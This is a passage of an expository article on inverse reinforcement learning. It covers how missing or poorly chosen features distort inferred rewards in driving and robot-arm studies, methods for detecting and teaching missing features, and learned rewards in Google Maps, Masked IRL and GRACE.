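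|V(robot) − V(expert)| ≤ ρ × ‖μ_robot − μ_expert‖

The feature counts μ include the missing features. Haug and colleagues call ρ the teaching risk. When the learner sees some features and lacks the rest, ρ is calculated by scaling the expert's full list of weights to length 1, then taking the length of the part that belongs to the missing features. An expert who cares equally about jerk, delay and risk has a ρ of 0.58 if risk is missing. For the driver who cares only about risk, ρ is 1, the highest possible value.

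A simple example has five squares in a row, with rewards that rise from −1 on the left to 1 on the right. The learner can observe only whether the agent is in the middle square. The expert goes right and then moves back and forth between the two best squares. The learner could go left and move back and forth between the two worst squares, and still match the expert exactly on the one feature it can observe.

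Haug and colleagues also prove that, under a technical assumption, if ρ is above zero then the expert's best policy is not the best one for any reward the learner can build from its own features, except a reward that is zero everywhere. An expert who does the task perfectly will therefore seem to make mistakes. A researcher who sees a driver pass up smooth, quick manoeuvres may conclude that the driver is careless, when in fact the researcher's list of features is incomplete. The researcher can't calculate ρ from the demonstrations, because it depends on the true weights, including those on the missing features.

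### Adding courtesy to the list

With real drivers nobody knows the true weights, but researchers can add a feature and see what happens to the others. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* describes an experiment with 153 recorded lane changes to the left on Interstate 80 in California. The researchers fitted two cost functions to the same 100 lane changes, one with a courtesy feature and one without, and kept the other 53 for testing. They set the weight on reaching the target lane to 1 in both fits:

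| Feature | How the researchers measured it | Weight without courtesy | Weight with courtesy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | exp(distance to target lane / lane width) | 1 | 1 |
| Speed | (speed − speed limit)² | 20,800 | 196 |
| Comfort | Jerk | 580 | 67,000 |
| Comfort | Steering rate | 391 | 236 |
| Safety | Sum of exp(−distance) over nearby cars | 4.37 | 6.53 |
| Courtesy | Extra cost to another driver | – | 98,900 |

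Without courtesy as a feature, the weight on speed is 36 times the weight on jerk. When courtesy is included, the weight on jerk is about 340 times the weight on speed. Neither ratio means much by itself, because the features have different units. But the units are the same in both fits, and the ratio between the two weights changes by a factor of about 12,000. Although both columns describe the same 100 lane changes, someone comparing them might think the first described drivers in a hurry and the second described drivers who wanted a smooth ride.

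The researchers don't discuss this change, since they were testing whether courtesy improves the model's predictions. Omitted-variable bias could explain it. Cutting in quickly forces the driver behind to brake, so courtesy is probably correlated with speed and jerk across possible lane changes. Alternatively, 100 lane changes may determine some of these weights very poorly, so a different sample might have changed them just as much. The researchers give no margins of error for the weights, so it is impossible to tell which explanation is right. Both explanations are good reasons not to treat either column as a list of the drivers' priorities.

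Adding the courtesy feature brought the planned trajectories significantly closer to the human ones on the 53 test lane changes. The paper concludes that "humans too are likely trying to be courteous". That may be true, but a driver who worries about a collision from behind would also avoid making the next car brake hard.

### Adding unpredictability

In *Does Unpredictability Influence Driving Behavior?*, Samavi, Shkurti and Schoellig (2023) used an experiment modelled on the courtesy one to test whether drivers keep further away from cars that behave erratically. They used 917 lane changes for fitting and 163 for testing, taken from Interstate 80, US Highway 101 and German motorways.

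Their basic reward had five features: distance from the target lane, difference from the speed of nearby traffic, rate of turning, and closeness in time to the cars ahead and to the car behind. To measure unpredictability, they ran an existing neural network that predicts where each nearby car will go, and recorded how far off its predictions were over the previous 0.2 seconds. They added two versions of the closeness features that penalize being near a car more when the prediction error for that car is larger.

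The new features reduced the average distance between planned and human trajectories in all seven test sets, by 1 to 14 per cent, with a weighted average of about 6 per cent. In the set with the largest improvement, the average error fell from 6.12 to 5.27 metres. The errors on individual lane changes varied by much more than this 0.85-metre reduction, with standard deviations of 4.93 and 4.06 metres.

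Samavi and colleagues acknowledge that any extra feature might improve the fit if it is different enough from the existing ones, and that erratic driving was rare in their data. That rarity makes the result harder to interpret. If every nearby car is perfectly predictable, the new closeness features have the same formulas as the old ones, so the fit can't show which version should get the weight. Any evidence for the new features has to come from moments when the predictions were wrong. Some of those moments may reflect errors in the recorded positions, which drivers couldn't have responded to, although the researchers smoothed the recordings to reduce such errors.

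In one test, the car ahead unexpectedly sped up, which made it harder to predict but also widened the gap. The human driver didn't hang back, but the model with the unpredictability features stayed cautious because its formula penalises unexpected acceleration as well as swerving.

### What the formulas measure

A feature's name usually describes what the researcher had in mind, but the weight applies to the formula used to calculate the feature. For example, many driving studies measure "comfort" with jerk, the rate of change of acceleration.

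de Winkel, Irmak and colleagues (2023), in *Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles*, tested the connection on 23 people. The participants sat in a moving simulator with their eyes closed and rated the discomfort of 136 short pushes in four directions. Discomfort rose with acceleration, as expected. But the researchers report that pushes with higher jerk, which were also shorter, felt more comfortable. (Their abstract also states that discomfort fell as the pushes got longer, which is hard to reconcile with this, so the result needs some caution.)

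The usual formulas disagree about such a push. Suppose the acceleration follows one cycle of a sine wave with peak A and frequency f. Adding up the squared jerk over the whole push gives 2π²A²f, and adding up the squared acceleration gives A²/(2f). The absolute jerk adds up to 4A, whatever the frequency. If the push now takes half as long and has the same peak acceleration, then:

| Formula | Change in the total |
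|---|---|
| Squared jerk | Doubles |
| Absolute jerk | Stays the same |
| Squared acceleration | Halves |

Wu and colleagues used squared jerk in their roundabout study, and Huang and colleagues included absolute jerk among their comfort features. If shorter pushes are more comfortable, squared jerk wrongly rates the shorter of these two pushes as less comfortable, and absolute jerk gives both the same score.

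Jerk is relevant to comfort. *Research on the Comfort of Vehicle Passengers Considering the Vehicle Motion State* found that while a vehicle was accelerating, passengers' comfort was correlated with jerk, acceleration and how easily they got motion sick. But comfort includes much more than forward jerk. Peng, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *User comfort and naturalness of automated driving*, asked 24 people to rate three automated driving styles on 24 stretches of simulated road. Sideways movement and rotation affected their comfort more than forward movement did. A driver who slows for bends to avoid sideways forces may therefore care a great deal about comfort and still get a small weight on forward jerk.

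Formulas for safety have similar gaps. Like the headway formula that Huang and colleagues used, exp(−distance) makes an extra unit of distance count for much more at close range. Measuring distance in feet instead of metres changes which distances count as close, and no change in the weight can undo that. The formula also ignores speed, so a car 20 metres ahead gets the same score whether it is pulling away or has stopped. Peng and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which both the distance to another car and the time to a collision affected how much risk people felt.

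Samavi and colleagues call their closeness features "time to collision", but the one for cars ahead measures headway, because it uses the driver's own speed and leaves out the speed of the other car. Two cars 20 metres apart, both travelling at 20 metres per second, will never collide if they keep those speeds, but the formula treats them as one second apart.

The formula chosen for courtesy can reverse a car's behaviour. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* defines the feature as how much worse off a car leaves another driver than some alternative would, and considers three alternatives: the car isn't there, the car does whatever helps the other driver most, or the car carries on as before. In one simulation, a person wanted to turn right in front of an approaching robot car. With either of the first two alternatives, the robot slowed to let the person go. With the third, it went first, because the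 person would have had to wait anyway if the robot had carried on as before. Since all three formulas are called "courtesy", a weight on courtesy means little unless the reader knows which one the researchers used.

### From a large weight to a priority

People who read fitted weights as priorities often reason like this:

1. Comfort is on the list of features.
2. The fit gives it a large weight.
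3. So the driver cares about comfort.

The first premise can fail because the feature on the list is a formula, such as squared jerk, that may measure comfort imperfectly. The second can fail because the size of a weight depends on the units used to measure the feature. Suppose both premises hold, so that the jerk formula measures comfort perfectly and the researcher expresses the weight as an exchange rate of two units of delay for one of jerk.

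The conclusion is still false for the driver who minds only risk. The argument also requires that nothing outside the list both matters to the driver and varies with jerk among the driver's options. People rarely state this premise, and it is false for this driver. The recordings of A, B and C can't test it, because they contain no measure of risk and the fit is perfect without one.

Inferring a lack of interest from a small weight also requires assuming that the list of features is complete. Delay got a weight of about zero, with the wrong sign, even though the driver would accept two units of delay only to avoid a whole unit of jerk. A priority that isn't on the list can't get a weight at all, so the fit without a courtesy feature would have shown no courtesy however much the drivers cared about it.

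### What better predictions can show

Researchers can test the list by adding a feature, refitting the weights, and checking whether the model predicts new recordings better. The test needs new recordings because, as the courtesy researchers point out, adding a feature can only improve the best possible fit to the data used for fitting. But an irrelevant feature shouldn't reliably improve predictions of data that the fit hasn't used.

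Huang and colleagues would have chosen the worse of two models if they had not tested them on new data. In one version of their shared model, the surrounding cars kept to their recorded paths instead of reacting to the driver. This reduced the error on the fitting data from 2.23 to 2.16 metres, but increased it on the test data from 2.68 to 3.17 metres.

If adding a feature improves predictions, that feature contains information about the expert's choices that the rest of the list lacks, but the expert may not respond to it. The driver who minds only risk doesn't care about jerk or delay, yet a thousand new choices by this driver among A, B and C would typically favour the model with those two features over random choice by the same thirty billion to one as before. That is overwhelming evidence that jerk and delay help to predict the driver's choices.

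Recordings in which the driver could choose manoeuvre D can reveal the error, but more recordings from the same kind of situation as before can't, because the relationship between jerk, delay and risk stays the same. If the driver has ten chances to choose D and never does, which happens about 60 per cent of the time, the choices are about 13,000 times as probable under a penalty on risk as under the fitted penalties on jerk and delay.

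A new feature also has to be compared with rival explanations. Huang and colleagues' interaction feature, which penalises making other cars brake, improved predictions on US Highway 101. Courtesy improved them on Interstate 80, and unpredictability improved them on both roads and in Germany. Each study compared its new feature with a list that didn't include the other two. All three features can make a driver leave more room or wait longer before moving over, so they may partly explain the same behaviour. They may also be compensating for a poor distance formula in the original list, if drivers like larger gaps than exp(−distance) can represent.

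A more convincing test would fit all three features together, along with a more flexible measure of distance, and check which of them still improves the predictions. It could also include a dummy feature that gives each lane change the courtesy scores from a different one. If the dummy improved the predictions almost as much as the real scores, the improvement would be weak evidence of courtesy.

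## Detecting a missing feature and asking the expert about it

A researcher can add a feature such as courtesy or risk only after thinking of it. A robot that learns from someone standing beside it can also detect a missing feature by checking how well its current features explain what the person does, and it can ask for help when they explain it poorly.

### A test of whether any reward fits

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) check for missing features using the choice sharpness β, which measures how reliably someone picks options with low penalties. Many methods fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues infer it along with the weights and call the inferred value the robot's situational confidence. If the list of features includes what the person cares about, some set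 of weights will make the demonstration look like a careful choice, and β will be high. If something important is missing, the demonstration should look haphazard whatever the weights, and β will be low.

For a demonstration τ with feature totals f(τ) and penalties w, the model is

P(τ | w, β) = exp(−β × w · f(τ)) / Σ exp(−β × w · f(τ′))

where the sum covers 1,500 sampled trajectories τ′. Since demonstrations can't separate β from the overall size of the penalties, the researchers consider only penalties whose length ‖w‖ is 1. They then use Bayes' theorem to compute a probability for every combination of 19 sets of weights and nine values of β between 0.01 and 100. One rule they propose is that the robot should stop and ask for clarification if the most probable β is below a threshold for every set of weights.

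Whether the robot detects a missing feature this way depends on which manoeuvres are available. Suppose the list contains jerk and delay but not risk, and the robot is watching the driver who minds only the risk from the car behind. While the driver can choose only A, B or C, the fit gives penalties of 1 on jerk and 0.5 on delay. Rescaled to length 1, these become 0.89 and 0.45 with a β of 1.12, the same as for a driver who minds jerk and delay, so the robot has no reason to ask. Then D becomes available, the smooth and quick manoeuvre that cuts in, and the driver hardly ever takes it. Now no penalties on jerk and delay predict the choices better than chance, so the best β is 0 and the robot asks for help.

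That alarm depends on ruling out negative penalties, which Bobu and colleagues did for practical reasons related to their task and planning software. If negative penalties are allowed, the fit gives −0.70 for jerk and −0.59 for delay, which corresponds to a β of 0.92. The robot would then be nearly as confident as before, but in an absurd description of the driver as someone who likes jerk and delay.

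### Twelve people and a cup of coffee

Bobu and colleagues tested the method by asking 12 volunteers to guide a seven-jointed robot arm by hand. The volunteers moved the arm, which held a cup of coffee, from a cupboard shelf, past a laptop, to just above a table. The researchers varied what they asked people to demonstrate but kept the same three features on the robot's list: efficiency (the sum of squared speeds), distance from the table and closeness to the laptop.

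When people were asked to keep the coffee away from the laptop, the robot inferred the right weights with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. The most probable β for one good demonstration was 100, the highest value on the grid. It was only about 1 for all 12 together, because two people had come too close to the laptop.

The experimenters asked people to keep the cup away from their bodies, but the robot had no feature for that. Its confidence was low for every set of weights, both for a single demonstration and for all 12, as it should be when a feature is missing.

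The test can also give a false alarm. In another task, people had to keep the cup close to the table, and the list included a feature for this. That feature added up the cup's distance from the table at every step, so the best movement was to drop straight to the table and then slide along it. Most people lowered the cup gradually instead, and a single demonstration of this kind gave no clear answer, though all 12 demonstrations together identified the right feature. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people choose. A badly chosen formula for a listed feature can also look much like a missing one.

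They also adapted the test to corrections, in which someone pushes the arm while it is moving. Here the confidence is

β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

where u is the push, u\* is the smallest push that would have changed the listed features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is a penalty on effort. Someone who wants the cup lower pushes straight down, so u and u\* are almost equal and β is high. Someone who twists the cup upright may lower it a little by accident. A much smaller push would have lowered it as much, so β is low and the robot barely changes its weight on height.

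In one study, 12 people made such corrections to a robot that sometimes lacked the feature they were trying to correct. In those cases, the robot's movements ended up significantly closer to the desired ones with the test than without it. The test made no significant difference when the feature was on the robot's list. Participants noticed that with the test, the robot learned fewer things they hadn't meant to teach, but they didn't rate it as significantly better at doing the task the way they wanted. This makes sense, because ignoring a correction doesn't teach the robot what the correction was for.

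### Learning to avoid the wrong thing

The most instructive result is a failure that occurred when Bobu and colleagues repeated the task of keeping the cup away from the body, with the person starting from a different position. Everyone did as they were asked, but some of the movements that avoided the body also stayed well clear of the laptop. From such a demonstration, the robot concluded with high confidence that all the weight belonged on avoiding the laptop, even though the person had been protecting their clothes.

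Other people took the shortest path around their body and ignored the laptop. Their demonstrations gave appropriately low confidence in every reward. When the researchers combined all 12, confidence was low overall, though slightly higher for avoiding the laptop than for anything else.

The test missed the problem because it detects only the part of a missing feature that looks like noise. By the rule for omitted features, the rest goes into the weights on the listed features. So when the laptop is a better stand-in for the body, the weight on the laptop is more wrong and the robot is less likely to ask.

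Bobu and colleagues consider the robot's inferences reasonable even here, because the robot either finds another feature that works or has low confidence. That is fair for this table with the laptop where it is. But if someone moved the laptop to the far side, a robot that had learned to avoid it might carry hot coffee right past the person's chest.

### Showing the robot a new feature

If the test indicates that a feature is missing, the robot has to learn what it is. More demonstrations are an inefficient way to teach it, because each one mixes the missing feature with everything else the person cares about. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) proposes feature traces instead. To teach "closeness to the laptop", the person holds the arm directly above the laptop, where the feature is strongest, and moves it steadily away until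 the distance seems safe.

The person never has to give a number. The robot assumes only that the feature falls along the trace, so every earlier position should score higher than every later one. A trace with 31 positions, about the average in their experiments, gives 465 such comparisons. A neural network φ learns to score positions so that these comparisons come out right, using the familiar model of noisy choice:

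P(s scores higher than s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

The training also pushes the starts of all the traces towards one common value and the ends towards another. The robot then adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero and updates that weight using the correction that its existing features could not explain.

People who knew the method could teach simple features, such as height above the table, with four traces. A feature that covered two objects and the space between them needed more. Twelve people new to the method taught three features with ten traces each, using a mouse to drag a simulated arm because the pandemic ruled out using the real one. Their features were much closer to the true ones than untrained features were, and not significantly worse than those the researchers taught in the same simulator.

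When only one feature was missing, even these novices' features gave the robot a better reward than the one a neural network learned from expert demonstrations alone. The advantage disappeared when the robot had to build its whole list from the novices' features.

Participants in the study were told which features to teach. Someone who corrects a robot has to work out for themselves what bothered them, and the study did not test whether people can do this. The researchers also suspect that people may not know how to trace something as abstract as comfort. In the laptop failure, nobody would have taught the robot anything, because it asks for traces only when its confidence is low, and its confidence was high.

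### Asking about features that vary

A robot can also have the right feature on its list and still learn little about it, because the person giving the demonstrations was attending to something else. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, look for signs of this in how much each feature varies across demonstrations. If someone always keeps a cup upright, its tilt will hardly vary. If the cup's distance from a laptop varies widely, the person may not have been paying attention to the laptop.

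They give each feature its own β, which stands for how much attention the person paid to it:

P(τ) ∝ exp(β₁w₁f₁(τ) + β₂w₂f₂(τ) + …)

Only the product of β and w affects the behaviour. If the product is zero for the laptop, the person may not care about the laptop (w = 0) or may have neglected it while demonstrating (β = 0), and the recordings are the same in both cases.

The method judges how much variation counts as large by simulating people who attend to different sets of features and comparing the real variation with theirs. It then names the features that people probably neglected and requests more demonstrations. In the user study, the request was "I am uncertain how to handle [feature]", followed by an instruction to focus on that feature.

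Twelve people taught a real robot arm to carry a mug under three conditions. The researchers scored each inferred reward by the movements it selected, on a scale where the difference between the best and worst available movements was 1. The average score rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature in its request for demonstrations. It fell by 0.018 when the robot asked for more demonstrations without naming the feature, and by 0.016 when it first showed how it planned to move. The difference is statistically clear but small.

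Most of the improvement came from how the robot interpreted the demonstrations. After naming a feature, it assumed that people were attending mainly to that feature and gave the others little weight. Without this assumption, the same demonstrations lowered the score by 0.017. When the researchers applied the assumption in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. They argue that only the explicit request justifies the assumption, and participants' reports support this. After a request, nearly everyone said they had emphasised the named feature, whereas people who had watched the robot move often picked the wrong one.

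People also understood the request differently. Some thought that focusing on the laptop meant showing a safe working distance, and moved closer to it than in the other conditions. Others kept as far away as they could. The standard deviation of the participants' average distances was 0.137, compared with 0.062 when the robot asked for demonstrations without naming a feature.

### When variation shows indifference

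Wide variation in a feature can mean that the person neglected it or that they don't care about it. To distinguish the two, Merker and colleagues use a language model, GPT-5.2, to judge whether a typical human would consider each feature necessary for the task. The robot ignores the features judged unnecessary and treats wide variation in the rest as a gap in the teaching. That will often be right, but it replaces the person's priorities with a typical person's. If someone doesn't mind coffee spilling on an old laptop, the robot will still ask them to show how to protect it. If they comply out of politeness, their new demonstrations will suggest that they care.

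The user study couldn't reveal this error because the researchers told every participant that all four features mattered, and the request always named the feature that the initial demonstrations had neglected. The researchers suggest that a future version could first ask the person whether the feature matters, which would add one short question.

A feature can also vary because the person is trading it against something else. The original three-manoeuvre driver dislikes delay but keeps accepting it to avoid jerk. As a result, the variance of delay across that driver's choices is 1.48, only slightly less than the 1.56 of someone who chooses at random. A robot that looked only at variance could easily conclude that the driver had ignored delay.

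A feature that varies little across demonstrations can also mislead. In the laptop failure, people whose demonstrations stayed clear of both their bodies and the laptop would have seemed to be consistently avoiding the laptop. A robot that asks only about features that vary would have had no reason to ask about the laptop, and it couldn't have asked about the body, which wasn't on its list of features.

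In a follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot asks people to choose between two movements instead of demonstrating again. It keeps what it has learned about the weights on well-taught features, leaves the weights on neglected ones open, and assumes that those on irrelevant ones are near zero. It picks pairs of movements that differ in the neglected features and tells the person what to look at. In simulations with few questions, these starting assumptions improved the results by up to 30.8 per cent over the standard way of choosing questions. In a user study, the assumptions and telling people what to look at each helped significantly.

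These questions take less effort to answer, but they also give the person less opportunity to correct the robot. When the robot has told someone to look at the distance to a person, it interprets the answer as if only that distance affected it. If the language model has wrongly classified the apple on the table as irrelevant, none of these answers can change the weight on the apple.

### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

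Feature traces have their own weakness when objects stand close together. If a cup is beside the laptop, moving the arm away from one also moves it away from the other. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) let the person change the scene instead. The robot repeats the same movement while the person moves the laptop in a virtual copy of the scene until the movement becomes acceptable. The arm's speed, posture, path and distance from the cup stay the same, so none of them can explain the improvement.

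The researchers tested this with a laptop that the robot should avoid and a nearby cup that it could ignore. From traces made by moving the arm, every model learned high penalties around the original positions of both objects. From traces made by moving the laptop, one model learned penalties close to the true ones. Its inputs were the gripper's position relative to each object, so moving the laptop to the left changed the laptop input in the same way as moving the gripper to the right, without changing the cup input. Two other models, which were more flexible, penalised too wide an area, and the network from the original work on feature traces could not link the penalty to the laptop at all.

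Ngui and colleagues made all the traces themselves and have not yet run a user study, so it is unclear whether people would naturally edit a scene in this way. They also claim that only the moved object can explain an edit. The edit does identify the object, but further edits may be necessary to find out what about its position mattered, because moving the laptop changes its distance from the arm, the cup and the edge of the table.

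Another test used a preference that depended on the cargo, where the robot should avoid the laptop only while carrying an open cup. The test added traces with a closed cup that people would mark "no preference". That label lets people express indifference directly, which the requests for more demonstrations do not.

### What each method asks of the person

| Method | What the person has to do | Error it can catch | Error it can miss |
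|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence test | Demonstrate the task or push the arm | A missing feature unlike anything on the list | A missing feature that goes together with a listed one |
| Feature traces | Know what is missing and show it getting weaker | A feature the robot can't yet measure | Confusion between objects that are always close together |
| Targeted explanations | Demonstrate again, focusing on a named feature | Neglect of a listed feature | A feature not on the list, or real indifference |
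| Targeted comparisons | Choose between two movements | Neglect of a listed feature | A feature wrongly dismissed as irrelevant |
| Environment edits | Move objects until a fixed movement is acceptable | Blame placed on the wrong object | Preferences about the movement itself, such as its speed |

None of these methods alone would be sure to catch the laptop failure. The easiest remedy would have been to move the laptop to the other side of the table and ask the same people to protect their clothes again. Their new movements would have made no sense as attempts to avoid the laptop, so the robot's confidence would have fallen. The volunteers who took the shortest path around their bodies provided some of this evidence by chance.

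More demonstrations with everything in the same place would not separate features that always change together. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a cup that is always next to a bowl. Some of the weights that fit the demonstrations perfectly rely on the bowl's position, which the person doesn't care about. To learn which object matters, the robot needs to see the cup without the bowl or be told by the person that only the cup matters.

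Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) use people's stated reasons to learn rewards in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*. Suppose someone always prefers a robot to pick up a large red box rather than a small blue one. Size and colour are perfectly correlated, so the choices alone can't show which one matters to the person. The researchers attach a short reason to each choice, such as "because it picks up the large box". Their method splits the numerical description of each movement into a part that matches the reason and a part that doesn't, then trains the reward to predict the choice mainly from the matching part. When the colours were swapped in testing, these rewards were up to 1.5 times as accurate as those from other methods.

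This method treats the expert's stated reason as true, so a mistaken or insincere one would become part of the reward. It is safer to use the reason to decide which situation to look for next. If the driver says they worry about the car behind, the researcher can start measuring that risk and wait for occasions when the smoothest, quickest manoeuvre means cutting in. If the driver then cuts in most of the time, they were wrong about the reason.

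## Learning the features from data

A researcher can also let a neural network compute the reward from raw recordings, such as positions, speeds or images, instead of from a list of features. The researcher then doesn't have to think of features like risk or courtesy in advance. If drivers respond to the car behind and the recordings include that car, the network can in principle learn this.

### From weights to a network

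The fit now adjusts the network's internal parameters θ instead of a few weights. The slope for each parameter is

slope = Σ [ρ_expert(s, a) − ρ_model(s, a)] × ∂r_θ(s, a)/∂θ

Here ρ is the expected number of times that the expert or the model takes action a in state s. The last term is how much the reward for that action changes with the parameter. The search raises the reward for actions the expert takes more often than the model and lowers it for actions the expert takes less often. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the last term is the feature, and the slope is the gap between feature counts, as before.

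Learning the features lets the fit use details that averages hide. If each manoeuvre has its own reward, the fit can distinguish the driver who never uses manoeuvre B from the driver who never uses D, although the linear fit gave both the same penalties. For the driver who never uses D, B scores 0.69 less than A or C, and D gets the lowest score the software permits. But these scores are only the driver's shares expressed as logarithms, and they can't be used to predict anything about a new manoeuvre. A network would give the new manoeuvre a score, but that score would depend on how the network happens to fill the gaps between recorded cases.

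Dropping the list also allows more rewards to fit the data. If the raw recording of each manoeuvre has 19 numbers, even a weighted sum has 19 unknowns. The driver's three shares give only two independent ratios, which leave at least 17 of those unknowns free. A network has far more unknowns, and it can also bring back potential shaping, such as the slow-lane bonus, which a short list usually excludes. The network's design, its starting values and when training stops, all unrelated to the driver, then determine which of these rewards the researcher gets.

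*Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that fine-tuning a language model on demonstrations is equivalent to a form of inverse reinforcement learning. The logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to each token (a word or part of a word) equals the task reward plus a potential term. Any model trained to copy text therefore already contains a reward that explains the text, but a researcher must make a further choice to separate the task reward from the potential.

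### Google Maps and a gate in Nottingham

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) defines the 16 to 24 per cent improvement in route quality as a relative increase in how often the system's best route exactly matches the traveller's. For driving worldwide, the share of exact matches rose from 42.8 to 49.6 per cent, while the average overlap rose less, from 69 to 72 per cent. The 24 per cent figure is for mopeds and other two-wheelers, which the researchers tested in only nine cities.

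In the same nine cities, they compared several kinds of reward for driving:

| How the reward scores a road | Routes matched exactly | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time plus hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | 68.2% |
| Weighted sum of features | 45.5% | 69.7% |
| Neural network | 46.3% | 69.6% |
| Separate correction for every road segment | 49.3% | 71.0% |
| Neural network plus the separate corrections | 50.3% | 70.9% |

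The best reward matched 7.6 percentage points more routes than the hand-tuned one, and the separate corrections achieved 6.5 points of that without the network. Nearly all of the system's 360 million parameters are these corrections. Each one can improve predictions about its own stretch of road, but it doesn't show why drivers use or avoid it. The features the paper lists include travel time, distance, surface, speed limit and road type, but not scenery. If drivers choose a road for its view, the effect probably ends up in that road's correction, mixed with everything else the features leave out.

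The researchers looked up some of the largest corrections. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate is never closed. The hand-tuned penalties sent people on a long, narrow detour, and the fit added a large positive reward to the gated segment. In Spokane, it added a large negative reward to a segment that the map showed as drivable but that was blocked by flexible posts. A third example, in Syracuse, was a road that is only sometimes closed. The large rewards in Nottingham and Spokane made up for errors in the map, so they are not evidence that people strongly prefer or dislike those roads.

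These corrections are useful, and they justify learning a reward rather than a policy. The same reward works for every destination, so the system can score each road once and then search for the best route on request. But a correction for one road can't apply to another, and models trained in one region predicted less well elsewhere. The paper attributes the weaker predictions to local preferences, though local map errors and road layouts could also explain them.

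The recordings came from people driving with the app's recommended route on screen. Some apparent preferences may therefore reflect drivers following earlier recommendations. According to the paper, the system will learn some rewards that don't reflect users' true preferences.

### Inputs that only accompany the reward

A network can also fit the data by relying on a feature that is only correlated with what matters. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) gives the example of a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network might learn to reward braking when the light is on, even though no driver brakes because of the light.

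The researchers looked for such errors in networks trained directly on the correct rewards, which should be easier than inferring rewards from demonstrations. In one simulated grid, the agent earned 1 for covering a goal square and 0 otherwise. The network learned to give about 1 whenever no goal was visible, which matches the correct reward if there is only one goal and the agent hides it on arrival. When the researchers erased the goal from the picture, the network gave about 1 even though the agent had not reached it. In the video game Seaquest, the network relied mainly on the score display.

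These errors didn't always hurt performance. In a grid with two goals, the network's rewards were wrong, but an agent trained on them did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. The agent trained on the wrong rewards would have failed badly if the grid had contained an object that deleted the goals. In 2022, Tien and colleagues described a similar problem, which they called causal confusion, in rewards learned from comparisons between trajectories rather than from demonstrations.

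### Using instructions to rule out inputs

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses language to identify which inputs the network should ignore. A robot arm carries a mug past a table, a laptop and a person. The state has 19 numbers: three for the gripper's position, nine for its rotation, three each for the positions of the person and the laptop, and one for the height of the table. Each demonstration comes with an instruction, such as "Stay away from the laptop".

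A language model, GPT-4o, reads the instruction and a description of the scene, and marks each of the 19 inputs as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0). This list of marks is the mask m. Training then minimises

L_IRL + λ × E[ Σₛ Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) × |r(s with input j changed) − r(s)| ]

The first term is the usual maximum entropy fit. The second adds random noise to one input at a time and penalises any change in the reward if the mask marks that input as irrelevant. Suppose the instruction concerns only the laptop, and noise in the person's position changes the reward by 0.3. This adds 0.3λ to the total, while noise in the laptop's position adds nothing. The network can still use an input marked as irrelevant if this improves the fit to the demonstrations enough to outweigh the penalty, so a mistake in the mask does limited damage. The alternative of setting irrelevant inputs to zero worked poorly when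 GPT-4o supplied the masks.

The researchers gave each simulated person a preference built from five features: distance from the table, the laptop, the person's body and the person's face, and the angle of the mug. The person could want more of each feature, want less of it or not care, which makes 242 possible preferences. The researchers scored each learned reward by how often it picked the better of two movements. Masked IRL beat earlier language-based methods by up to 15 per cent and needed up to 4.7 times less data. On a real arm, with 1,200 demonstrations by two experts, the gap between its chosen movements and the best available ones was 45 per cent smaller than with the standard language-based method, and 59 per cent smaller when the masks were perfect.

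With clear instructions, the masks never discarded a relevant input, but about a fifth of the inputs they kept were irrelevant. With vague instructions such as "Stay away", nearly half of the kept inputs were irrelevant. The researchers therefore had another model, GPT-5, complete the vague instructions by comparing the demonstration with the shortest path. Its completions included the right meaning 76 per cent of the time, and the share of kept inputs that were irrelevant fell to about 30 per cent.

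This could have prevented the laptop failure, in which people were protecting their clothes but the robot inferred that they were protecting the laptop. Given the instruction "Keep the cup away from me", a correct mask would mark the laptop's position as irrelevant, so the network would have to fit the movement without using it.

But the mask reflects what the language model infers from the instruction, and people often leave things out. Someone who says "Stay away from the laptop" may also keep hot coffee away from their face without thinking to mention it. The mask would then make the network less likely to learn a real concern shown in the demonstration. The simulations couldn't reveal this error, because the researchers generated the instructions from the artificial people's preferences. Those preferences came from five features that the researchers had listed by hand, so the tests also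 don't show what happens when a person cares about something nobody has listed.

### Rewards written as code

*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write the reward as a readable Python program. The model is first given some expert trajectories and some random ones, and writes a set of programs meant to give expert states high scores and other states low scores. The method then measures how well each program separates the two. It favours the better programs and gives the model the states they scored wrongly so that it can correct them. After many rounds, the method keeps the best program. For some tasks, it also trains an agent on that program and adds the agent's behaviour to the examples that should score low.

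The programs work well for training. On 20 simulated tasks with coloured balls, keys and doors, eight expert trajectories per task were enough for a perfect separation. An agent trained with a single program for all the tasks succeeded 92 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent with the true reward and 31 per cent with a neural method that had 2,000 trajectories per task.

Some of the programs look like statements of purpose. One for setting a timer on a phone gives a reward of 0.2 for opening the timer tab, up to 0.7 for entering the right digits in order, and 100 when the time matches the request. However, the program receives the request in words, so the method didn't have to infer that part of the user's aim. The program also gives the full 100 as soon as the digits are right, even if nobody has started the timer, though the user presumably wants it to run.

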